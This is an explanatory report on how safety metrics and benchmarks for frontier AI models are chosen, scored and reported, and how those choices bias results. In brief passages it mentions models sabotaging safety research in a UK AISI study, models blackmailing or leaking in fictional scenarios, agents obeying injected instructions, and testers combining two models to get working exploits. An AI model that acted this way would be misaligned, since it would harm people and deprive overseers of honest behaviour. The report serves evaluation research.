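# Who chooses the safety metrics for frontier AI models, and how the choice biases evaluations

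## How a safety metric is chosen, and by whom

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing a model, the company that built it tests it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour. The company publishes some of the results in a model report, also called a model card or system card, which it releases with the model. Customers, journalists and governments use the numbers in the report to judge whether the model is safe enough.

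Each of those numbers comes from a metric, which is a rule that turns a model's observed behaviour into a figure, such as the share of dangerous requests it refused or the share of attacks that succeeded (the attack success rate). A benchmark is a fixed set of test items plus a metric for scoring them. The people who make metrics and benchmarks decide which danger to examine, what to ask the model, what counts as a failure and whether to publish. They usually work for the developer. Testing firms under contract, public institutes, industry consortia and lawmakers also have some say, but seldom over all of these decisions.

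### The choices behind one number

In September 2026 the American developer Anthropic reported a "harmless response rate" of 94.67% for its model Claude Fable 5.1, meaning that about 95 of every 100 harmful prompts in the test got an answer that did not help with the harm. The figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted customers. Fable 5.2 succeeded Fable 5.1 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but the September figure is a useful example because Anthropic explained much of how it arrived at the number.

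The first choice is which hazards to test. Anthropic tested 16 areas under its own Usage Policy, the rules its customers accept. Harms outside those areas cannot lower the score, and a reader who sees only the score cannot know which harms were left out. Lawmakers have some influence on this choice, because Anthropic keeps a framework for assessing systemic risks to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Public institutes can choose their own hazards. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research, which a refusal rate would not have shown. They had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab.

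The next step is the construct, the property that a metric stands in for. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for judging AI tests, gives "trustworthiness" and "mathematical reasoning" as examples. Nobody can measure these directly, so an evaluator needs a working definition and a proxy. *Position* (2025), a position paper on measuring generative AI, separates the loose background concept from the "systematized" concept, the precise version written down before building a test. Harmlessness is also a construct, and Anthropic's precise version is that the answer must not facilitate the requested harm. There are other versions. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on early best practices that evaluators consider marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what a web search already offers. An answer that repeats the first page of search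 results adds no marginal risk, even if it helps somebody do harm.

A score is valid to the extent that it supports the claim drawn from it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, compares naming the capital of Laos with picking it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Both tasks test geography, but they give different kinds of evidence about what a person knows. Similarly, a model that spots errors planted in a laboratory protocol has not shown that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment. According to *Measurement to Meaning*, a claim needs more justification the further it goes beyond what was measured. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, notes that a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading" where the link between measurement and claim is weak.

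For its longer test conversations, Anthropic's policy experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics, and a Claude model then plays the user. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic had 98 such cases in 10 risk areas. It ran each case ten times, which made nearly 1,000 conversations but tested only 98 ideas about what a bad actor might try. The test format also affects the results. On child safety, Fable 5.1 answered 99.90% of single harmful prompts harmlessly but behaved appropriately throughout only 84% of the longer conversations. The 94.67% figure covers single prompts.

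Test items also change between reports. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a harmless rate of 98.51% for an earlier model, Fable 5, on the consumer site claude.ai. By September, the reported rate for the same model on the same site was 99.54%, a difference Anthropic attributed to "routine evaluation updates". The reported failure rate had fallen by more than two-thirds in under six weeks, and someone who read only the September card would not have known it had changed.

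The score also depends on the harness, meaning the software around a model in a test (its prompts, tools, memory and retries). Anthropic's model scored 94.67% without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation, and 99.53% with the claude.ai system prompt. Failures were about eleven times as common without the system prompt. Neither test included the monitoring that Anthropic runs on real traffic.

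Results on tests of dangerous ability also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's strongest performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. When Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 on ExploitBench, a test of skill at attacking software, it used the benchmark's own harness but raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12. The model averaged 3.96 flags (partial successes) in a single uninterrupted attempt and 4.18 when the harness prompted it to keep trying. Safeguards made a far bigger difference. On CyberGym, another hacking test, Sonnet 5 reproduced 52.7% of the target vulnerabilities with safeguards off and none with them on. Both results are correct, but the first measures the model's ability and the second measures the product with its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to test both.

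Next, someone has to decide how strictly to grade the answers. Anthropic calls its grading of the harmful prompts "deliberately conservative". In one scenario, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic counted many such answers as failures because of their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A drugs charity might well have passed them. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the previous release came from prompts about illegal substances, so a more lenient rule on harm reduction could have closed much of it.

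Graders are often language models. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI judges altered definitions of safety. Judges that followed the new definitions would have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but these judges changed 5% on average. Independent evaluators also disagree about what to count. Fable 5 passes some sensitive questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score, while its competitor Vals AI published two scores, one with those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

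The single figure also averages over 16 areas and seven languages. In a plain average over prompts, an area with 500 prompts counts ten times as much as an area with 50, and a model can do badly on one grave subject with little effect on the total. A plain average also describes only the items in the benchmark. NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses a statistical model in its report AI 800-3 to estimate accuracy on the wider range of questions that the items represent, and to show how hard each item is.

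A model can pass or fail a safety test only after someone sets a threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires extra safeguards. For example, a model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold when it can replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Developers set many of these thresholds themselves and can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updated two, for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Developers also interpret results near a threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and used simulated people as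 targets. Both objections are reasonable, but the use of simulated people would weaken the evidence from a reassuring score just as much.

Finally, the developer decides whether anyone outside the company sees the score. Selective reporting means choosing which evaluations to publish based on their results. Anthropic ran a set of election-integrity conversations internally over a couple of launches before first reporting scores in July 2026, and said it did so to validate the test. Validating a test before relying on it is sound practice, but an outsider cannot tell whether a developer was doing that or waiting for a good result.

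### Two models and a ranking that flips

A model can fail by answering a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. In a hypothetical comparison, Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while Model B refuses 95% and 2%. Which model is better depends on how much weight each kind of failure gets.

On harmful requests alone, A wins by 99 to 95. To take both errors into account, an evaluator needs a weight *w*, the number of wrongly refused harmless requests that are as bad as one answered harmful request, and a share *p* of harmful requests in the test set. The cost per request is then:

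- model A: 0.01 × *w* × *p* + 0.30 × (1 − *p*)
- model B: 0.05 × *w* × *p* + 0.02 × (1 − *p*)

A has the lower cost when *w* × *p* / (1 − *p*) is greater than 7. The 7 comes from the gaps between the models: A wrongly refuses 28 percentage points more of the harmless requests and wrongly answers 4 points fewer of the harmful ones, and 28 divided by 4 is 7. For a test set of 1,000 requests the totals look like this:

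| Harmful / harmless requests | Weight of a harmful answer | Cost of A | Cost of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 1 | 155 | 35 | B |
| 500 / 500 | 10 | 200 | 260 | A |
| 900 / 100 | 1 | 39 | 47 | A |
| 10 / 990 | 10 | 298 | 25 | B |

Each model behaves the same way in every row. If only one request in a hundred is harmful, as in the last row, A scores better only if one harmful answer counts for more than 693 refusals. That weight may be far too low for nerve gas recipes, but it is absurdly high for swear words.

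The same thing happens with real models, although they differ by less. According to the July card, Sonnet 5 on claude.ai had a harmless rate of 99.20% and refused 1.54% of harmless prompts, against 98.54% and 0.47% for Opus 5. If both kinds of error count equally, Opus 5 does better on a test set with half harmful and half harmless prompts, and Sonnet 5 does better once harmful prompts make up more than about 62%. Readers can make this comparison because Anthropic publishes both rates. Its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks outside researchers to count both errors too.

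Developers set such weights in their products all the time. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's safeguards "conservatively" at its launch in June, accepting that they would sometimes catch harmless requests (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Some of that reduction may reflect better classifiers, and some a new view of how much harm it does to turn away a biologist.

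Safety metrics have no neutral setting, so someone has to choose. Equal weights are still a choice, and a test set split half and half assumes a mix of cases that almost certainly doesn't match the real world. The fact that a developer made these choices is therefore not evidence of bias. The important questions are which choices distort the conclusion and who can check them.

### Goodhart's law and selection bias

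In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose the maker of model B trains it to refuse every request that contains the word "explosive". Its score on harmful prompts rises because many of them contain the word, but the score no longer measures safety well, since the model also refuses chemistry students and a patient attacker can rephrase the request.

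Selection bias can occur even when nobody has optimised a model for a test. If the maker of model A publishes the 99% and leaves out the 30%, readers are misled even though the 99% is accurate. Chance can produce the same effect. If a developer runs ten equally good tests on a model whose true rate is 95%, and each test has a typical random error of one percentage point, the highest of the ten results will average about 96.5%. Reynolds cites research on both optimisation and selection, which found that public benchmark scores overstated performance compared with scores on hidden items that researchers had built independently, and that the choice of benchmark alone changed the ranking of models.

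Optimising for a test and picking the best score afterwards need different remedies. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new NIST programme that scores models on blind test data. This makes it much harder to optimise for the test, but a developer can still pick the most flattering score afterwards. To prevent this, outsiders need a list of the planned tests, fixed before anyone has seen a result.

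### Who can check the choices

Official guidance covers parts of the chain. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from January 2026, covers reporting and the choice of objectives and benchmarks, but it is voluntary. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes test construction, the interpretation of results, adversarial testing of safeguards (including refusal tests), and evaluations of AI agents. This guidance therefore offers little help to anyone who wants to check a figure like 94.67%. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers publish some test items and hide the rest, so that outside experts can judge a test's validity without all of it leaking into training data.

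Hired testers see more, but the developer often sets the terms of their work. Anthropic contracted Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, using tasks it had already used for earlier models. A third firm, Gray Swan, wrote its own tasks. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that in all 11 the model had done only what company policy allows, such as patching a flaw or explaining a class of vulnerability. In four of them, however, the testers got a working exploit after a weaker model turned Fable 5.1's material into an attack or supplied the missing part. Anthropic argues, perhaps correctly, that the weaker model did the critical work and could probably have managed alone. The count of working exploits is therefore zero or four, depending on whether it includes exploits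 that Fable 5.1 helped produce but did not produce alone.

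## What 210 safety benchmarks measure, and why the same tests persist

Developers write some safety tests themselves and take others from benchmarks published by academics and companies. Outside testers, regulators and journalists use the same published benchmarks, so gaps in them affect everyone's results, including those of people who gain nothing from a good score. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of these benchmarks to see which risks they test for, how they score those risks and how well the scores relate to real-world harm.

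### What the benchmarks cover

The reviewers searched papers from the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, along with preprints, for the word "benchmark" combined with terms such as "safety", "bias", "privacy" or "red teaming". Two reviewers first coded ten benchmarks to agree on definitions. The team then divided up the full set and coded it in batches, with a second member checking each entry. They stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks and coded 50 more to be sure.

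| What the benchmark does | Number of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only for known, predefined risks | 170 | 81% |
| Scores mainly or only as pass or fail | 166 | 79% |
| Tests single exchanges, with no follow-up | 143 | 68% |
| Takes its definitions from an outside framework, rule or standard | 79 | 38% |
| States its blind spots | 72 | 34% |
| Grades how severe a harm is | 36 | 17% |
| Grades severity and gives a principled reason for the grades | 14 | 7% |

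A typical test for a known risk is a fixed list of jailbreaks, or prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Of the 40 benchmarks that went further, 33 searched for new versions of an expected risk, for example by automatically altering attack prompts. Five tested for failures that machine-learning researchers know well but safety testers had mostly overlooked, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data. Only two looked for behaviour nobody had predicted.

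The 170 benchmarks that test only for foreseen dangers are easier to excuse than the 72 that don't describe what they leave out. A fixed list of questions can only cover dangers its author thought of, and those need testing too, but a paragraph on what a test omits takes little effort to write. Pass-or-fail scoring is fine for a narrow question, but not for a benchmark that includes both insults and weapons recipes. Most of the 36 benchmarks that grade severity rely on their authors' judgement or a language model's, or give no reason for their grades.

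Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the counts as indications of a trend, because the counts come from hand coding. They also define safety broadly enough to include benchmarks for fairness and privacy, so the 81% may not hold for specific kinds of tests, such as tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

### From a refusal rate to real requests

Most benchmarks in the sample also ignore how often people make each kind of request. A model that refuses 95% of requests in two categories looks equally safe in both, even if one kind of request is a hundred times as common. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

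(1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

The result estimates the fraction of all requests in which the model answers a harmful request in that category. For Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, the refusal rates come from AirBench 2024, a benchmark built from government regulations and company policies. The shares come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

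Two of the four results in the paper's main table are wrong:

| Category | Share of requests | Refusal rate, main table | Printed result | Formula with that rate | Formula with the appendix's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.0005 | 0.978 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 | 0.000011 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.0014 | 0.951 | 0.00007 | 0.000069 | 0.000069 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.0079 | 0.806 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
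| Sexual content | 0.0593 | 0.848 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

For violence, the calculation is 0.194 × 0.0079, or about 0.0015, and for sexual content it is 0.152 × 0.0593, or about 0.0090. The appendix reverses the two refusal rates (0.848 for violence and 0.806 for sexual content), and with those rates the formula produces the two printed results, but for the opposite categories. The main table therefore seems to have swapped both the rates and the results between the two rows. This apparent error makes violence look like the largest exposure, when sexual content is six to ten times larger, depending on which rates are used.

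At the appendix's rates, the model would answer roughly 11 requests about self-harm and 11,500 requests for sexual content in every million requests it receives. Its failure rates in the two categories differ by a factor of nine, but the estimated numbers of answered requests differ by a factor of about a thousand.

The weighting can also reverse a comparison between models. Averaged over the four categories, Claude 3 Opus refuses 85.1% of the test prompts and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, refuses 82.9%. But Opus is weaker on sexual content, the most common category. Summed over the four categories, the formula gives about 20,000 answered requests per million for Opus and 13,700 for Llama.

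That does not make Llama the safer model. The sum counts an erotic story and instructions for an attack as one failure each, and Yu and colleagues say that the frequency of failures does not measure their severity. They also warn that WildChat's users may not be typical. The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts, which nobody has shown.

Accounting for a model's popularity can also change how it compares with others. In a worked example on American teenagers, the reviewers tested how chatbots respond to users who describe a suicide attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 each fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large for the OpenAI model, mainly because the reviewers put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. A parent choosing a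 chatbot needs the failure rate, while a health ministry needs the burden to decide which company to call first.

### Why old tests stay in use

Critics have pointed out weaknesses like these for years, but the same benchmarks remain in use. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre reviewed about 100 critical studies in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). They attribute this persistence partly to path dependence, in which early and sometimes accidental choices limit later ones. Branford and Kraft make a related argument from political philosophy in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

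Researchers often first adopt a test because it is convenient. A team releasing a model needs something to test it on, so it publishes a benchmark alongside. If the model becomes popular, other papers cite the benchmark too, although its makers may never have meant it to become a standard. In an extreme example from image processing, one of the field's standard test pictures came from a 1972 *Playboy* centrefold. According to the most credible account, researchers needed an image and someone happened to walk in with a copy of the magazine.

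Researchers then treat citations as a sign of quality. A researcher who needs a safety test picks one that other papers have used, and the new paper adds another citation. Eriksson and colleagues cite a survey of 3,765 benchmarks, of which only a small minority were ever widely adopted.

The old test also has the advantage of existing scores for older models. A developer who wants to show that this year's model is safer than last year's needs scores for both. With a new benchmark, even a better one, somebody has to test the earlier models first, which costs money and may be impossible if their makers have withdrawn them.

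Reviewers add to the pressure to use the same tests. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the field expects researchers to report results on the dominant benchmarks even when a more specialised test would suit the task better. Branford and Kraft argue that refusing harms researchers professionally, since colleagues may not recognise work that uses other criteria as progress.

Finally, people build software around a test. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for toxic language, uses an online service, Perspective API, to score model outputs. Larger evaluation suites adopted the benchmark, and with it the service's standard for toxicity, despite the service's known biases. The service is due to close, so anyone continuing the old series of scores will need a different scorer. A change in the scores could then come from the scorer or from the models.

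Nobody in this chain has to act in bad faith. Branford and Kraft stress that most researchers want good measurements and that each step is defensible on its own. They still hold the large laboratories more responsible, because those laboratories have the money and influence to change the standard and also benefit from the present one. This is a moral argument, and the paper does not measure how much any laboratory gains. Eriksson and colleagues collected only critiques, so they cannot say how often benchmarks work well. They also found those critiques by following citations from well-known papers, the same process by which benchmarks become entrenched.

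Familiar tests also have benefits. A shared benchmark lets outsiders compare companies, and a developer that switched tests with every release could hide a decline. Keeping a test becomes a problem once it no longer separates the best models. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis of 60 widely used AI benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. Replacing old tests with new ones would help only a little, because 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old.

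People who build safety benchmarks do not necessarily rely on them. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five such developers. Those working in industry said they based their own safety decisions on internal evaluations rather than published benchmarks. These evaluations drew on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback. One interviewee suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks as part of a public-relations campaign, while another hoped that independent benchmarks could hold AI developers to account.

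Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. He assumed that AI companies would soon train on any public prompt, so he gave each dataset an estimated expiry date. The other four had made no updates and planned none. One of them had meant to update his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone was using it. Papers can therefore continue to cite a public test after it has become outdated.

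Five interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, and the participants worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, not the most dangerous abilities of frontier models. Frontier developers run some public benchmarks, as Anthropic did with CyberGym, but the evaluations they publish may differ from the ones they use to decide whether to release a model.

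### Does a safety score measure anything beyond capability?

In *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and several universities raised a more basic doubt about existing benchmarks. If safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as the result of safety work. The researchers called this practice "safetywashing" and proposed a way to test for it.

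They started with 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of general ability, covering areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had an average of 0 and the same spread. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination captured 70.8% of the variation, which suggests that a model good at one of these tests is usually good at the others. Each model's capability score is

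capability = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*₁₂*z*₁₂

where each *z* is the model's rescaled score on one benchmark and each *v* is the weight that the analysis gives to that benchmark. The scores ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model, down to −7.56 for a very small version of Qwen.

Ren and colleagues then compared the models' order on capability with their order on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 when the two orders match, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, it is 0.9. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another.

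MT-Bench, in which a language model judges answers to 80 multi-turn questions, had a correlation of 0.787 with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, the correlation was 0.621. Developers had treated both as tests of alignment with human preferences, but their correlations with capability were much like those of any other ability test. The amount of computing used to train a model predicted the results about as well as capability did. Ren and colleagues also found high correlations for ETHICS, which tests knowledge of everyday moral norms, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

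A safety improvement can be real even when scores on the benchmark correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more may well make fewer false statements, which benefits its users. The correlation only undercuts the claim that the developer did something for safety beyond making the model more capable. To support that claim, a developer would have to show that its model scores better than others of similar capability. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either, since randomly assigned scores would also have a correlation close to zero.

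The result also depends on which models are compared and how the benchmark scores them. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *Safety, or Just Capability?* with up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one benchmark they used, R-Judge, a model labels each of 571 records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The official metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right.

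A model can get quite a good F1 score without being able to tell safe records from unsafe ones. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives it an F1 of 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 real models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

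F1 scores on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When Wang and colleagues scored the same answers by specificity, the share of harmless records a model correctly labels safe, the correlation fell to 0.16. R-Judge therefore looks like a capability test only when it is scored by F1. The choice of models mattered just as much, since the correlation between specificity and MMLU was 0.85 across the first nine models and fell to 0.16 only after the researchers had tested 20.

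Weak models can also get undeserved credit for safety. AgentHarm gives an AI agent harmful tasks with several steps and measures how much of each task it completes. An agent that refuses gets a good safety score, but so does one that tries and fails. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B was one of the less capable, but it had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1. It also had the worst specificity on R-Judge, 0.04, meaning it labelled nearly every harmless record unsafe.

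In fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse (the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes capability and safety as only partly correlated and notes that safety training reduced vulnerability more than general progress would predict. The 2024 finding therefore holds for particular benchmarks and metrics, not for safety tests as a whole. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and planned some stages after seeing earlier results, so their exact correlations are tentative too.

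### How far a model's rank depends on the suite

Even a developer that wants an honest comparison has to choose a suite of tests, and that choice can move a model from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 26 small open models on five widely used suites. The models had between 124 million and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough to run on phones and other devices. OLMo 2 1B came 4th on AirBench and 24th on SALAD-Bench, a suite of more than 21,000 prompts. Llama 3.2-3B came 7th on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests, and 23rd on SALAD-Bench, so its developer could truthfully publish either rank.

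Much of the instability comes from answers that are neither harmful nor a clear refusal. A language model judges each answer, giving 0 if it is harmful, 1 if it is safe and 0.5 if it is ambiguous. Small models often write something irrelevant or incoherent, especially when a prompt is complicated, and get half a point for it. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, ranked 5th of the 26 models on AirBench. It beat Llama 3.2-1B, a 2024 model trained to follow instructions, even though Llama gave clear refusals twice as often, because 69% of GPT-2's answers were ambiguous, against 8% of Llama's.

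The order of those two models depends on what the ambiguous answers are worth:

| Treatment of ambiguous answers | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2-1B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as harmful (0) | 0.24 | 0.50 | Llama |
| Count as half safe (0.5) | 0.59 | 0.54 | GPT-2 |
| Count as safe (1) | 0.93 | 0.58 | GPT-2 |
| Leave out | 0.77 | 0.54 | GPT-2 |

GPT-2 did give fewer harmful answers, 7% against 42%. A model that cannot follow a request is harmless in a sense, but of little use to a company that needs a working product. Shaik and colleagues recommend publishing the share of ambiguous answers next to the average. In a comparison of 16 of the models, changing how ambiguous answers were treated moved a model's rank across a range of 7.4 places on average on HarmBench, but less than one place on Simple Safety Tests. The latter uses 100 short and obviously dangerous prompts, which left few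 answers ambiguous.

The BBQ suite tests for social bias with multiple-choice questions. One small DeepSeek model often replied "Okay" instead of choosing A, B or C, so its accuracy was close to zero. Someone who saw only the score could easily mistake this for severe bias.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers ran the tests. SALAD-Bench used a different judge and a shorter answer limit than the other suites, and Shaik and colleagues had to convert its results to the three-point scale themselves. Larger models give far fewer ambiguous answers on AirBench, so this problem should affect frontier models less.

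Larger models' rankings also vary between benchmarks. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests from users, but 17th on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. GPT-4.1 nano came first on InjecAgent and 13th on AgentHarm. These differences don't necessarily mean the tests are flawed, because they measure different things. A company whose agent reads strangers' emails should care more about InjecAgent, while one that offers an agent to the public should also look at AgentHarm.

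## What developers put in their model reports and what they leave out

When a model ranks high on one suite of tests and low on another, its developer can publish either result, or neither, and everyone else has to rely on what it publishes. Some researchers have audited the public record by counting who reported what across many models. Others have read a few reports closely to see whether they gave outsiders enough information to judge the tests.

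### Who reports which results

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders publish on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on each subject: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for a result with enough detail to interpret it.

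Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by subject, and a published study of bias nearly always has detailed results on bias, while a developer's report scores zero on every subject it skips. The 0.77 may also overstate the detail in release reports, since the paper's quarterly averages for the 186 release reports work out at about 0.56. The higher figure presumably includes results that developers published later. The scores measure only detail, so a bad test with good documentation still gets a 3.

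Developers now report less on some subjects than they used to. The average score for environmental costs, weighted by the number of models, fell from 1.71 for models released in 2022 to 0.23 for those released in the first three quarters of 2025. The average for bias fell from 0.94 to 0.57. The mix of developers changed over those years, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta documented its bias tests well for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent one. The decline on bias may not last, since the average rose to 1.09 in the final quarter of 2025, though that figure covers only 11 models.

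Only 8% of the release reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Outsiders can test a model for bias themselves, but they can't find out whom a company hired or how much electricity it used unless the company tells them.

That audit left out dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons. A broader audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), gathered about 102,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. That party was usually an outsider, such as an independent leaderboard, rather than the developer, but a second party rarely checked the result.

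Checking matters because reported scores often differ. The researchers found 181 groups of scores in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Across all pairs with more than one reporting party, the share was only 7.2%. The threshold also does not account for chance. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores on two runs will differ by five points or more about half the time by chance alone.

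Readers can rarely tell why two scores differ. In 96.5% of cases, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. For the 180 pairs where both the developer and an outsider had published a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

Safety benchmarks did better in one respect: results that came from the developer alone made up 0.8% of their record, compared with 12.5% for general ability and 15.1% for tests of AI agents. This is encouraging for public safety benchmarks, but developers also rely on private tests that outsiders can't rerun, and the model report is usually the only source of information about them.

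### What a reader needs to know about a weapons test

In 2025 a group of researchers drew up a checklist for such reports, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The standard, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out, covers benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons risks. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

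| Group | What the report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test relates to, the results that would confirm it or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, the scoring rules, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts, tools and other methods used |
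| Performance | Typical and best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts did and who they were, or another comparison and a reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, a forecast for coming models, the time allowed to study results before release, and any disagreements |

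STREAM rates how well developers report a test, so a worthless test could meet every criterion and a careful one could fail because nobody described it. Perhaps the hardest requirement for developers is to state what evidence would overturn their conclusions. If a company never says which scores would have worried it, it can call any score reassuring.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped develop the STREAM standard, applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. Two analysts rated most of the tests independently, the group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

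Sixteen of the 23 criteria in their tally were met, in full or in part, by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting all 16. OpenAI's best-documented test was ProtocolQA, which covers troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and it met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria there. Anthropic met 11 of 23 on its best-documented test, and Google's highest count was 5 of 19.

None of the three met the remaining seven criteria. They printed no sample questions, didn't fully describe how they elicited the models' capabilities, and didn't say which specific results would have changed their conclusions. Anthropic, for example, reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers couldn't tell whether the model had recalled textbook facts or planned something.

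Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed only steady improvement. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the test. Even so, readers will worry more about a model that matches experts than about one that beats last year's model.

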